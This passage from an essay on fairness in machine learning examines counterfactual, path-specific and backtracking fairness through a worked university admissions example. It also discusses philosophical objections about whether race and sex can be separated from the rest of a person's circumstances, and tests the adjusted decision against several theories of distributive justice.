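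Counterfactual fairness did particularly badly, because the only policy that satisfied it was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance of admission, whatever their race or test score. A form of path-specific fairness that removed only the effect of race through opportunities and test scores gave the same result.

A simple proof shows that only a lottery is fair in this sense. Under any fair policy, some applicant has the highest chance of admission. If she had belonged to the other group, she might have got any of a range of scores, and fairness requires her actual chance to equal the average chance of people in that group with those scores. Since nobody's chance is higher than hers, the average can equal hers only if all of those people have the same chance as she does. If she could have got any score at all, everyone in the other group must have that chance. Everyone in her own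 group must then have it too, since their chances are also averages over the other group. If the college added an input that race does not affect, such as age, it could base admission on that input alone, so it still could not use test scores.

The exception is when race changes everyone's score by the same amount, as it does in the admissions example. Belonging to group 1 lowers every applicant's score by exactly 10 marks, so the university can satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting cut-offs 10 marks apart. Residualising does this by admitting members of group 0 with at least 73 marks and members of group 1 with at least 63.

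The residualised rule isn't dominated either, because with the same number of places, the university could raise the average grade only by admitting fewer people from group 1. The rule picks the same students the university would pick if it predicted everyone's grade as accurately as possible, added 9 points for members of group 1, and filled its places from the top. A dean might think a 9-point bonus is too large or too small. In 1971, Richard Darlington wanted selectors to state the size of any such bonus openly, but residualising sets it without anyone having to mention it.

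All this depends on P keeping the same background factor in either group. In the version of the example based on Silva's argument, where the correlation was only 0.5, only a lottery is counterfactually fair. If the university admitted 38% of applicants by lottery, their average grade would be 60.5. If it instead admitted the best 40% of group 1 and the best 36% of group 0, the average would be 65.3 and it would also admit more students from group 1. Nilforoshan and colleagues think that such cases are normal and constant effects are rare. This is plausible, because race affects people's schooling in many different ways.

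### Replies to the theorem

Silva replies to complaints of this kind that anyone who expects counterfactual fairness alone to produce an efficient allocation has "seriously misunderstood it". Counterfactual fairness restricts the information that goes into a prediction. The institution then makes a separate decision, in which it can consider other factors, such as a minimum intake of students from a particular background.

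This helps less than it seems to, because a university that applies a single cut-off to a counterfactually fair prediction also makes counterfactually fair decisions, and the theorem applies to those. To avoid the theorem, the university has to let the sensitive attribute influence the decision after removing its effect from the prediction. That may be a sensible policy, but its supporters can no longer say that the decision would have been the same if the applicant had been of another race.

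A stronger reply is that "everyone" in the theorem means officials who judge admissions only by who gets in and who graduates. The theorem is valid for those preferences, but it does not cover someone who believes that race should not affect an applicant's chances, whatever the consequences. It also does not cover someone who would rank applicants within a group differently, for instance by preferring the one who got the same score at a worse school.

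Which results the officials count also matters. In the formula for u(x), a student who graduates counts in full, even if she would have graduated from another college after a rejection. The simulation's equations imply that about 50% of the target group would graduate if admitted and 41% if rejected, compared with about 68% and 59% of the other applicants. Admission therefore raises the graduation rate by about 9 percentage points in both groups. A college that wanted to increase the total number of people with degrees would favor the applicants whose chances it could improve the most, many of whom would have middling scores. The theorem would still apply to such a college, but the college would prefer different students from those the officials in the simulation prefer.

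Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that institutions should put their goals, including diversity, directly into what they are trying to maximise. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how a decision will affect people and to find out what the public wants.

In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) first discard every policy that could be improved for one group without making the other worse off, and then choose the fairest of those that remain. For example, suppose that a programme can afford to train half of the people in two equally large groups, and that training raises earnings by 2 units in group 1 and 3 units in group 0. If fairness means that both groups gain the same amount on average, training nobody is perfectly fair. Their method rules this out because it wastes the money, and instead trains 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, so that each group gains 1.2 units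 on average. The method was meant for welfare and health programmes, where few people would accept worse health for everyone to achieve equality. It protects only each group's average, so some individuals may still lose.

### Fairness in repeated decisions

Many institutions make decisions about the same person repeatedly, and each decision affects the next. In the PowerED study, a computer program chose each week whether patients at risk of misusing opioid painkillers would get a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a human counsellor. The choice depended partly on how much pain the patient reported. Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so a program like this could underestimate their pain and give them fewer calls from counsellors.

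In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimated what each patient would have reported with a different ethnicity, sex, age group or level of education. They matched percentiles, as Lum and Johndrow did, but also took each patient's history into account. They repeated this for each week because one week's call can affect the next week's pain. They trained the program on all versions of each patient at once.

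The researchers tested their method on data from 207 patients over 12 weeks. When they switched a patient's ethnicity, a program that used all the information changed its choice of call 46% of the time. Leaving ethnicity out reduced this to 17%, and their method reduced it to 10%. For sex, leaving it out worked slightly better than their method (6% against 9%). The researchers had to estimate the switched patients' data with their own technique, so these figures depend on how accurate that technique is.

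The fairer program scored 57.26 on a measure of how well patients did, the same as the program that used ethnicity. But choosing calls at random scored 56.92, and the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the analysis. The choice of call seems to have mattered so little in these data that we can't use them to estimate how fairness affects patients' results. In the researchers' simulations, the fairer methods generally produced worse results.

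The method makes the calls fair but does not correct differences in patients' later opioid use. If two patients get the same calls but only one benefits, the method makes no adjustment. It also treats earlier calls as fixed, so a patient whom the program treated unfairly in the first week gets no compensation in the second.

### Equalising the later outcome

In 2024, Zuo and colleagues proposed lookahead counterfactual fairness, which applies the counterfactual test to a person's outcome after she has responded to the prediction, for instance by improving her qualifications. The residualised rule fails this test even if nobody changes their behaviour, because P would earn 59 on average but would have earned 68 if she had belonged to group 0.

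It isn't always possible to equalise later outcomes by changing decisions. Take applicants with 66 marks. If the university admits them, those from group 1 earn 4 points less than those from group 0. Let g be the number of points by which group 1 does better than group 0 if the university rejects them and they study elsewhere. If it admits both groups with the same probability p, the difference in their expected grades is

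−4p + g(1 − p)

which is zero when p = g / (g + 4). This is a genuine probability only if g is at least 0, so group 1 must do at least as well as group 0 after a rejection. If group 1 does worse everywhere, no policy can treat people with the same mark alike and also give them the same expected grade.

Bian and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy can be fair in both its decisions and its outcomes only if neither group does better than the other under both decisions. There is then essentially only one such policy, and it may be unattractive. For example, if g were 1 at every mark, the university would have to admit every applicant with a probability of 20%, which is again a lottery.

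Equal outcomes are easier to achieve if the university may treat the groups differently. Suppose that everyone it rejects would earn 50 elsewhere. Among applicants with 66 marks, it could admit everyone from group 1 and 69% of those from group 0. Both groups would then earn 59 on average. But the rejections would lower group 0's average without helping group 1, which is the usual objection to levelling down.

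Perfect fairness of both kinds is rare, so Bian and colleagues look for policies in which neither kind of unfairness can be reduced without increasing the other. Among these, they pick the one that best serves the institution's goal. They report that on data from a Belgian car insurer and the training programme, this gave fairer decisions and outcomes for a modest loss of revenue.

### Changing what causes the outcome

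Most of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness soon looked beyond predictions. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) call adjusting predictions "too little, too late", because people have already lost opportunities by the time anyone collects the data. They ask how a government should spend a limited budget to improve people's lives without adding to the advantages of a privileged group.

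In their main example, a city can pay for one of two people to move to a neighbourhood with good transport. The move would add $100,000 to the income of someone from a minority over ten years. It would add $150,000 for someone from the majority, who faces no discrimination there. A city that wants to maximise total income will therefore always help the majority. To prevent this, the researchers set a limit, τ, on how much anyone may benefit from their group membership:

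(expected outcome in actual group) − (expected outcome in other group) < τ

If τ is $50,000 or less, the city cannot pay for the majority person to move, because $50,000 of the benefit would be due to group membership. It has to help the minority person instead, and total income is $50,000 lower than it could have been. The limit applies only to advantages, so the minority person still gains $50,000 less from the move than she would as a member of the majority. The method does not make the new neighbours less prejudiced.

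The university could try something similar. Suppose the 4 points group 1 loses after admission are due entirely to paid work during term, and a grant would let the students give up that work. P's expected grade would rise from 59 to 63. She got the same score when only the direct route counted as unfair, but with the grant it would be an accurate forecast. The university could use the full prediction with its usual cut-off and admit 34% of group 1 instead of 12%, without any question about whether admission was good for those students. If the loss came from lecturers marking the students down instead, a grant would not help, and the university would have to change how it marks.

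The other 5 points come from the exam, and by the time P applies it is too late to do much about them. Someone would have to spend money on schools before then. Kusner and colleagues applied their method to data on New York City schools to ask which ones should get funding for advanced classes so that more students would take college entrance exams.

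## Whether race or sex can be separated from the rest of a person's circumstances

The university treated P's group, A, and her background factor, U, as separate facts about her when it calculated that she would have got 76 marks in group 0. Some philosophers and legal scholars think this calculation is meaningless if A is race or sex. In their view, so much of a person's life is part of her race or sex that without it there would be no person to place in the other group.

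### What separability requires

A causal model assumes that each of its equations describes a separate mechanism, which could change while the others stayed the same. This is separability, or "modularity" in the technical literature. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain it with the Berkeley admissions of 1973, for which the usual model has two equations:

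department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

If sex can be separated from the rest of a person's circumstances, we can imagine sending every applicant to the mathematics department and asking whether men and women would be admitted at different rates. The department an applicant applies to would no longer depend on sex, but the equation for admission would have to stay the same.

In the admissions example, separability means that P has background factors she would keep in either group, and that the same equations would hold after she moved. It also means that if somebody closed the 10-mark gap in the exam, group 1 would still lose 4 points in the first year. (Fawkes and colleagues questioned a different assumption, that background factors have the same distribution in both groups.)

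The 4-point loss might well disappear if the exam gap did. Suppose lecturers mark group 1 down because of its reputation for weak exam results, and the penalty is always 0.4 times the gap in average exam marks. With a gap of 10 the penalty is 4, so the data look the same as before. If schools improved and the gap closed, the penalty would fall to zero. A university that treats only the exam route as unfair gives P a score of 64, but she would earn 68 in a world without the exam gap.

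A modeller could fix this by adding the group's reputation to the diagram, but the critics think adding a variable would not fully solve the problem for race and sex.

### Effects of race, or parts of it

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) starts from the usual definition of a causal effect, which is the difference between what happens to something under one treatment and what would have happened to it under another. The effect of race would then be the difference between what happens to a Black person and what would have happened to the same person if they had been white. The statistician Paul Holland objected in 1986 that race cannot be a cause in this sense, because nobody can assign it in an experiment. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this is the wrong objection, since a comparison can make sense even if nobody can carry it out.

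Kohler-Hausmann's own argument starts from the view, shared by most social scientists, that people created racial categories over centuries, through slavery, immigration law and segregated housing and schools, rather than finding them in biology. In the United States, a person's race affects the medical care their mother receives before they are born, where they live and what school they attend. The comparison requires changing a person's race at the moment of a decision while keeping the rest of them the same, but nobody could do that without also changing the history that led up to the decision. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking what would happen if Germany were Uruguay but otherwise the same country. Without its history, institutions, culture and language, Germany would have nothing distinctively German left to change.

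Defining race as skin colour or some other visible sign could make the comparison workable, but race would then be like freckles. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this leaves out what makes racial discrimination a distinctive wrong. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and condemns it. To apply it, we need to know what the category means in a particular society and what fair treatment would be.

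A supporter of counterfactual fairness can agree with much of this, because the method changes everything that P's group has affected, including her schooling. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore need to claim further that many of these supposed effects are part of what race or sex is.

A cause exists separately from its effect, as a thrown rock exists separately from the window it breaks. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms are parts of a water molecule, not causes of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that going to Mass and believing in the resurrection are parts of Catholicism in the same way. If all Catholics gave up both, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now.

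They say the same about sex and choice of subject. The Berkeley diagram has an arrow from sex to department, which treats sex as separate from women's tendency to avoid mathematics. In their view, being a woman in our society partly means belonging to the group that people steer away from mathematics. If that stopped being true of women in general, the category would change. So we learn little about discrimination at Berkeley by asking how its departments would have treated women in a world where women applied for mathematics as often as men.

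To support this, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps wrong, but it does not resemble sex discrimination. It would start to resemble it if people with attached earlobes also had different schooling, careers and social standing. A direct effect of sex on admission is therefore discriminatory only because of the wider pattern that causal methods separate from it.

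The argument is more convincing about societies than about individuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that someone can be a Catholic without going to Mass. Similarly, one woman applying for mathematics does not change what it means to be a woman. Counterfactual fairness involves imagining a change to one person at a time, so the meaning of the category can stay the same. But the university still has to decide which facts about P would change along with her group.

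### Which version of the person?

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this kind of causal diagram, takes his test of employment discrimination from an American court. The test is whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". The philosopher Lily Hu questions this test in an essay for Phenomenal World (2019). A reader of Jessica's blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with an employer who bans afros and other high-volume hairstyles for everyone, simply because he finds them unprofessional. He passes the test if hair counts as part of "everything else" and may fail it if hair counts as part of race. Another reader replies that Pearl was asking about the employer's intentions, and that unequal effects are a separate question.

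Hu's second essay, Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), applies the problem to path-specific methods. Jamal is a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7, and an employer has to decide whether to call him back. To judge whether the decision is fair, we need to know who Jamal would be if he were white:

| White counterpart | School | Grade average |
|---|---|---|
| Identical apart from race | Jamal's | 3.7 |
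| Adjusted for the racial gap within the school | Jamal's | 3.9 |
| Adjusted for the national racial gap | A nearby, mostly white school | 3.82 |

Hu names two real schools, but both are in fact mostly Hispanic, so it is best to treat the case as invented. An employer who required an average of 3.85 would call back only one of the three. Each gap is a fact, and Hu argues that no further causal fact determines which one is right.

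The university has the same problem with P. Suppose that 4 of the 10 marks separating the groups arise within schools, and the other 6 arise because group 1 attends worse schools. If P were in group 0 but stayed at her school, she would get 70 marks, the same as Q. If her school changed too, she would get 76. With the direct loss also removed, her predicted grade would be 65 in the first case, the same as Q's, and 68 in the second. Even if the university measured both the gap within schools and the total gap precisely, it would still not know which to use.

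Hu concludes that people judge outcomes first and draw their diagrams to fit, keeping a diagram if it leads to results they find fair and relabeling the routes if it doesn't. This is probably true of many people, but the diagram can still be useful. Someone who has to say whether P's school would change may discover that she has been treating schools as fair in one case and unfair in another. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) offers researchers principles for spelling out such hidden assumptions.

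### Race as a bundle

Clark and Madelyn Glymour defended the causal view in a 2014 commentary, "Race and Sex Are Causes". Defenders of this view say that race can be a cause even if we can't change it in practice, as long as we can imagine an intervention that would change it. This answers Holland, but Kohler-Hausmann already grants the point and doubts instead that anyone can say what the imagined intervention would be.

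A more promising defence is to read "if she had been of another race" as shorthand for several narrower changes. P could have gone to the school across town, or an examiner could have marked her paper without seeing her name. Each of these makes sense on its own. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow made a similar proposal in 2016, describing race as a "bundle of sticks". A researcher cannot change the whole bundle but can change a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect, and study the effect.

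Kohler-Hausmann replies that this assumes each stick would keep its effects if the others changed. She makes the same complaint about VanderWeele and Robinson's interpretation of the racial gap in health that remains after a regression has accounted for income and neighbourhood. They suggest it is the gap that would persist if Black families had the same range of incomes and neighbourhoods as white families. She questions whether race would still have the same relationship to health in such a different society.

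This problem is more serious when the imagined change is larger. A scholarship that moves ten pupils to a better school leaves the social meaning of race much as it was, but equalising incomes across the whole country probably would not. Treating race as a bundle of circumstances also makes more work for the university. Residualising removes the whole 10-mark gap even if the university doesn't know what caused it, whereas a university that relies on narrower changes has to measure the effect of each one.

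Silva is more dismissive of the objection, which he calls a "zombie". He says its proponents observe that race has many aspects and that no single intervention obviously controls them all, then conclude that no aspect of race can be a cause. He also quotes a remark that many of the statisticians who make such claims have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race or sex affects anyone's SAT score. That interest may explain why some people like the conclusion, but it does not show that the conclusion is false.

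Silva is right that the inference fails, since poverty also has many aspects and hardly anyone concludes that it has no effects. But Kohler-Hausmann's claim is narrower. She can accept that a name or a school affects what happens to people and still deny that such effects add up to "the effect of race", or that an estimate of that effect could settle whether someone has suffered discrimination.

### Perceived race

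In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed the more modest goal of measuring the effect of a decision-maker's perception of race. Researchers change what an employer or prosecutor believes about a person's race, usually by putting a different name on the same file. Karvonen and Marks did this with language models. The change is easy to make, happens at a definite moment, and leaves everything earlier in the person's life fixed. This approach also fits the view that decision-makers should answer for their own conduct and not for the whole history of racial inequality.

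The university could use this approach to find out how much of group 1's 4-point loss comes from its lecturers, by giving them the same essays under different names and comparing the marks. The approach is much less informative about the 10 marks that the group loses in the entrance exam, since unequal schools may have caused that gap before anyone at the university had heard of the applicants. So evidence about perceived race can support removing the direct route, but it can't justify residualising the exam.

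Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceived race is not separable either. In their example, an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches shows people a woman who waves a stick and mutters, sometimes while wearing a pointed hat. When she wears the hat, people see a witch casting a spell, and when she doesn't, they see a woman talking to herself. The hat changes how they understand everything else in the scene. Names can work the same way. Studies have found that names common among Black Americans also lead readers to form beliefs about income and criminal records.

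This creates a difficulty for any study that tries to hold everything except race constant. Suppose a prosecutor reads two files that differ only in the suspect's race, and neither suspect has been arrested before. If the prosecutor knows that Black people run a higher risk of arrest, a clean record is more surprising in the Black suspect's file. Making the records identical on paper has made them different in what they suggest to the reader. (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that this is bound to happen when groups are unequal, and they cite another paper by Hu, "Normative Facts and Causal Structure".)

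Gaebler and colleagues found in 2022 that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white suspects at similar rates when their files were similar. They took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on the decisions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this evidence rules out discrimination only if suspects with the same record should get the same treatment. If prosecutors should instead make allowance for discriminatory policing, equal charging rates could be unfair.

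On this view, experiments with names still provide good evidence of discrimination. Most people believe that applicants with the same qualifications deserve the same response, and the experiments show whether employers give it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend that moral premise, because statistics cannot establish it.

### Keeping the attribute fixed

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, try to avoid the problem by never changing anyone's race. They use backtracking counterfactuals, in which they suppose a different result and work back to the starting conditions that would explain it, leaving all the equations unchanged. The university asks what would have had to be different for P to get in as a member of group 1, rather than what would have happened to her in group 0.

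With a cut-off of 62, the answer depends on which prediction the university uses:

| Prediction | U needed, A = 0 / A = 1 | Marks needed, A = 0 / A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −6 / 12 | 64 / 72 |
| Averaged | −2 / 8 | 68 / 68 |
| Residualised | 3 / 3 | 73 / 63 |

P has 66 marks and a U of 6. To get in, she needs 6 more marks under the full prediction, 2 more under the averaged one and none under the residualised one.

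To turn this into a test of fairness, the analyst chooses an opportunity set, S, containing the changeable things that represent a person's chances. The prediction gives a person equal opportunity if, for every possible result y,

P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y, this person's actual data) = P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y)

The asterisks mark imagined alternatives. The left side describes the circumstances in which this person would get the result, and the right side describes the circumstances in which people in general would get it.

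If S contains only U, and applicants could in principle have had any value of U, the residualised prediction passes and the other two fail. If S also contains exam marks, every prediction fails, and so would admission by lottery, because applicants in group 1 get 10 fewer marks for the same U.

Bynum and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of 5,000 law students. When they included the entrance exam score in S, none of their four predictors passed, although one was random and another was the residual model, which satisfies ordinary counterfactual fairness. They got a similar result with invented hiring data, in which circumstances related to age had affected one of the qualifications. They conclude that an institution in this position has to change whatever made the qualifications unequal. Otherwise, it has to decide that the inequality is morally acceptable and remove the qualification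 from S, after which a prediction can pass.

This approach avoids the complaint that nobody knows who P would be in group 0, since she never leaves group 1, but it doesn't avoid the whole objection. For simplicity, the researchers divide the hidden causes in the hiring data into circumstances related to age, which people cannot change, and factors unrelated to age, which they can. If race shapes as much of life as Kohler-Hausmann thinks, a similar division for race would count very little as changeable.

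The comparison between groups also depends on what U measures. Under the residualised prediction, applicants from both groups need a U of 3, but they have the same opportunity only if scoring 3 marks above average means the same thing in each group. Reaching that score might take far more work in a school with no laboratory. To rule that out, the university would have to separate an applicant's efforts from the conditions that came with her group, which the critics say it cannot do.

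### Which claims survive

If the objection is right, the university has to give up some of its claims about P but can keep others.

| Claim | Does it need separability? |
|---|---|
| Group 1 averages 10 marks less than group 0 | No |
| Residualising admits 38% of each group | No |
| P would earn about 59 if admitted | No, because only her admission changes |
| Lecturers give an essay a lower mark when the name suggests group 1 | No, because only the name changes |
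| P would have got 76 marks in group 0 | Yes |
| Being in group 1 costs 5 points through the exam and 4 directly | Yes, if "costs" means that group is the cause |

If the objection is right, counterfactual and path-specific fairness would be meaningless for race and sex, because both depend on claims like the last two. They might still make sense for attributes that are easier to separate from a person's other circumstances. Statistical parity would still make sense for race and sex, because it compares only the groups as they are. Rosenblatt and Witter thought that counterfactual fairness added little to parity in practice, and under this objection it would add nothing for race and sex.

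Hu would rather start by asking what results a racially just procedure should produce. She gives the example of Stuyvesant, an elite public high school in New York that admitted fewer than ten Black students in one year. In her view, we can decide whether that is acceptable by thinking about what such schools are for, without calculating how the applicants would have done if they had been white. Her argument will not persuade someone who thinks a fair test justifies whatever results it gives.

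The university could also defend the residualised prediction by saying that P did better than 73% of her own group while Q did better than 50% of his, and that it is fair to compare people with others who grew up in similar conditions. The university would then not need to claim that P would have got 76 marks in different circumstances, but it would have to assume that her group is a reasonable guide to her conditions. An applicant from group 1 with rich parents and an excellent school would get the same allowance.

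## Testing an adjusted decision against theories of distributive justice

Someone who compares P with other people from similar conditions relies on a view about distributive justice, the branch of political philosophy concerned with how benefits and burdens should be shared. Philosophers disagree about which inequalities are unjust and about what people should have equal amounts of. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) lists welfare, resources such as income, and capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do. The university hands out places, but a place matters to P mainly because of what it leads to, so a rule might distribute places justly but still lead to an unjust distribution of grades later.

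The right rule may also depend on what is being distributed. Binns cites Michael Walzer's idea that different "spheres" of life have their own standards of justice. A test is a reasonable way to choose between job applicants but a bad way to decide who may vote, even if everybody could take it. Most people would consider a university place more like a job than a vote.

The table shows what nine theories imply about the residualised prediction, and about who should get the place if only one is left. The reasons follow.

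| Theory | What it is about | Unjust inequalities | Does residualising satisfy it? | P or Q? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers open to talents | Positions | Those not based on qualifications | No | Q |
| Fair equality of opportunity (Rawls) | Prospects of getting positions | Those due to social background | Only if group is the only background that matters | P, if U is talent and motivation |
| Luck egalitarianism | Resources or welfare | Those that people did not choose | No, it leaves other luck in place | Depends on their choices |
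| Rank within type (Roemer) | Final benefits | Those between people of equal rank in different types | For places, but not for grades | P |
| Desert | Rewards | Those that do not match contribution, effort or sacrifice | Not reliably | Q on contribution, perhaps P on effort |
| Priority | Benefits, which count for more if the recipient is worse off | Those that cost the worse off too much | Roughly, for places | P, if she is worse off and gains as much |
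| Sufficiency | Having enough | Those that leave someone below the minimum | Depends on the minimum | Either, if both have enough |
| Entitlement (Nozick) | Property and other holdings | Those due to force, theft or fraud | It requires no adjustment, except perhaps as compensation | The university may choose |
| Relational equality (Anderson) | Social standing | Those that make some people inferior to others | Not by itself | No general answer |

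### Qualifications, talent and social class

The least demanding of these views is careers open to talents, also called formal equality of opportunity. Anyone may apply for a position, and the best qualified applicant gets it. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, point out that this standard permits a lot. An employer who demands a degree from everyone meets it even if prejudice keeps many women from getting degrees.

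On this view Q should get the place, since he has the higher mark and the higher expected grade. Heidari and colleagues equate the view with deleting the sensitive attribute, but the two don't quite match, because after deletion the university would also reward marks for what they indicate about an applicant's group. Averaging out the attribute, which Johnson and colleagues linked to this view, fits it better.

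John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity requires more than this. People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. If U measures talent and willingness, residualising satisfies the principle, because applicants with the same U have the same chance of a place in either group. P then comes before Q.

But U is what remains of a mark after subtracting the group average, so it includes the effects of money. Suppose that in both groups, having rich parents adds 4 marks to a child's result and having poor parents subtracts 4. If P's parents are rich and Q's are poor, removing the effect of class lowers P's U from 6 to 2 and raises Q's from 0 to 4. A follower of Rawls would then give the place to Q. Residualising by race or sex alone does not remove the effect of class, the inequality that most concerned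 Rawls.

Rawls was also writing about the institutions of a whole society. Fair equality of opportunity would mean giving P a better school, and a more generous score at eighteen is at best a substitute. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) describes how heavily computer scientists rely on Rawls, and cites Fazelpour and Lipton's warning that philosophers developed such principles for an ideal society, far from real decisions.

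### Luck, effort and rank

Rawls accepts inequalities that come from natural talent only if institutions make them benefit the worst off as much as possible. Luck egalitarians object that nobody chooses their talents. In the 1980s Ronald Dworkin, G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson argued, in different ways, that inequalities are just only when they result from people's own choices, including gambles they knowingly took. They differed about what to equalise. Dworkin chose resources, for example, while Arneson chose opportunities for welfare.

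A luck egalitarian would have to know how much of U comes from talent and how much from effort. P's 6 marks above average might consist of 10 marks from natural talent, minus 4 because she worked less than most people. Q might have started 5 marks behind in talent and made them up by working harder. In that case a luck egalitarian would give Q the place, although residualising puts P first. With different figures, P's lead might be even larger than the one residualising gives her.

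This is awkward for Loftus and colleagues, who based their case for removing the effect of A on luck egalitarianism. They cite studies in which most people wanted to redistribute benefits, with the amount depending on how much control the recipients had over their situation. By that standard, the university should also remove the effects of parents' income and schooling, and perhaps those of talent. If it removed the effects of everything applicants didn't choose, it would have little left to base a prediction on.

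It is often unclear what counts as a choice. Binns notes that the COMPAS questionnaire asked about crime among defendants' families and neighbours. A luck egalitarian would object to those questions even if the answers had nothing to do with race. Some people do choose their neighbourhood, but someone may have stayed in a violent area to help it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a similar point about people who give up paid work to care for relatives. Standard luck egalitarianism doesn't compensate them for being poorer, because they chose to do it. The same problem arises at the university if group 1 loses 4 points because its students take jobs to support their families.

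The economist John Roemer proposed a way to apply luck egalitarianism without measuring anyone's effort directly. He groups people with the same circumstances into types and compares people by their rank within their type. He reasons that the overall distribution of effort in a type is a fact about the type, and no member is responsible for it. Heidari and colleagues illustrate this with four job applicants, using years of education as the measure of effort. Alice has 5 years and Anna has 3, while Ben has 7 and Bob has 5. Alice and Ben each rank first for their sex, so they should have the same prospects. Alice may even get a better job than Bob, although they have the same amount of education.

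If group is the only circumstance, P is at about the 73rd percentile of her type and Q is at the 50th, so P gets the place. Residualising always produces Roemer's ranking in the admissions example because U varies equally in both groups. If the standard deviation of U were 5 in group 1 and 10 in group 0, the two rankings could differ. P would then be at the 88th percentile of her group, and a member of group 0 with a U of 8 would be at the 79th. Roemer would rank P first, but the residualised prediction would favour the other applicant. Lum and Johndrow's method of matching percentiles follows Roemer more closely.

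However, Roemer wants people of equal rank to end up equally well off, not just to have the same chance of a place. A member of group 0 at the 73rd percentile would earn an average grade of 68, while P would earn 59. The residualised decision therefore satisfies his rule only if the place itself counts as the benefit.

The results also depend on which circumstances define a type. Roemer thinks each society should decide this democratically. Including more circumstances removes more luck but leaves fewer people in each type to compare. If every circumstance were included, each type might contain only one person. Everyone would then rank first in their own type, and the university would have no way to choose.

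### Desert, priority and having enough

One natural view is that places should go to the people who deserve them. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things that can make someone deserving: their contribution, their effort and the burdens they bear. If contribution means future grades, Q deserves the place. P may deserve it more on the other two counts if she studied at a poor school while doing a job. Her residual doesn't show whether she did, because she could have got the same mark through talent or a good tutor.

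Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. They do not object to inequality as such. In Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, the prioritarian goal is to make this sum as large as possible:

k × (average benefit to the worse-off group) + (average benefit to the better-off group)

where k is greater than 1. Take the benefit to be getting a place and passing the first year. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, a switch from the full prediction to the residualised one gives this benefit to 235 more people in group 1, as before, but to 330 fewer in group 0 (379 instead of 709). The residualised prediction is therefore better if k is more than about 1.4.

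Group 1 has 32 extra failures but still gains overall unless one failure is more than seven times as bad as one pass is good.

The maximin rule, the extreme version of priority, makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. The most famous example is Rawls's difference principle, under which inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. With the same number of places as the residualised policy, a maximin university would admit about 40% of group 1 and 36% of group 0. About 36% of each group would then get a place and pass. This policy would favour group 1 slightly more than residualising does, because more of group 1 fail.

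These calculations treat each group as if it were one person. But most prioritarians care about individuals, and a poor applicant from group 0 may be worse off than a rich one from group 1. *Rawlsian equity* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual preferences, with a rule that uses neither marks nor group membership. If this course was P's fourth choice and Q's second, the place should not go to Q unless P gets something she prefers.

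Sufficientarians care only that everybody has enough. If "enough" means that at least 30% of each group get a place and pass, the residualised policy meets that standard and the full prediction does not. If the threshold is 10%, both policies meet it. If P and Q could each get a decent education elsewhere, a sufficientarian has no reason to prefer either policy.

### Past transactions and present standing

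Robert Nozick rejected all attempts to make holdings fit a pattern such as equality, need or merit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received through voluntary transfers from others who were entitled to it. On this view, a private university could give its places to P, Q or anybody else. Heidari and colleagues describe a corresponding rule for algorithms that lets a business use any information it legitimately holds, including race.

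But Nozick also had a principle of rectification, which requires people to put right past injustices in how holdings were acquired or transferred. If officials had taxed group 1 to pay for schools that its children were not allowed to attend, group 1 might have a claim to compensation. Residualising would be an odd way to pay it. The university may have done nothing wrong, Q would bear part of the cost, and the 62% of group 1 who still don't get in would receive nothing. (Nozick did suggest that, when nobody can trace the original wrongs, a rough rule of thumb might be to do as much as possible for the worst-off group. That would bring him surprisingly close to the maximin rule.)

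Anderson thinks philosophers have focused too much on what share each person gets. In her theory of relational equality, the aim is a society whose members stand as equals, and unequal incomes can be acceptable if nobody has to live as an inferior. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) reports a related argument by Iris Marion Young that respect cannot be divided up like goods, because it consists in how people treat one another.

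To decide between P and Q on this basis, we would have to ask whether lecturers treat group 1 with contempt, or whether a 12% admission rate means that nearly all judges and doctors will come from group 0. We cannot answer either question by comparing the scores of P and Q. The residualised prediction would help with the second problem, but it might make the first worse if lecturers came to assume that students from group 1 had got in on easier terms.

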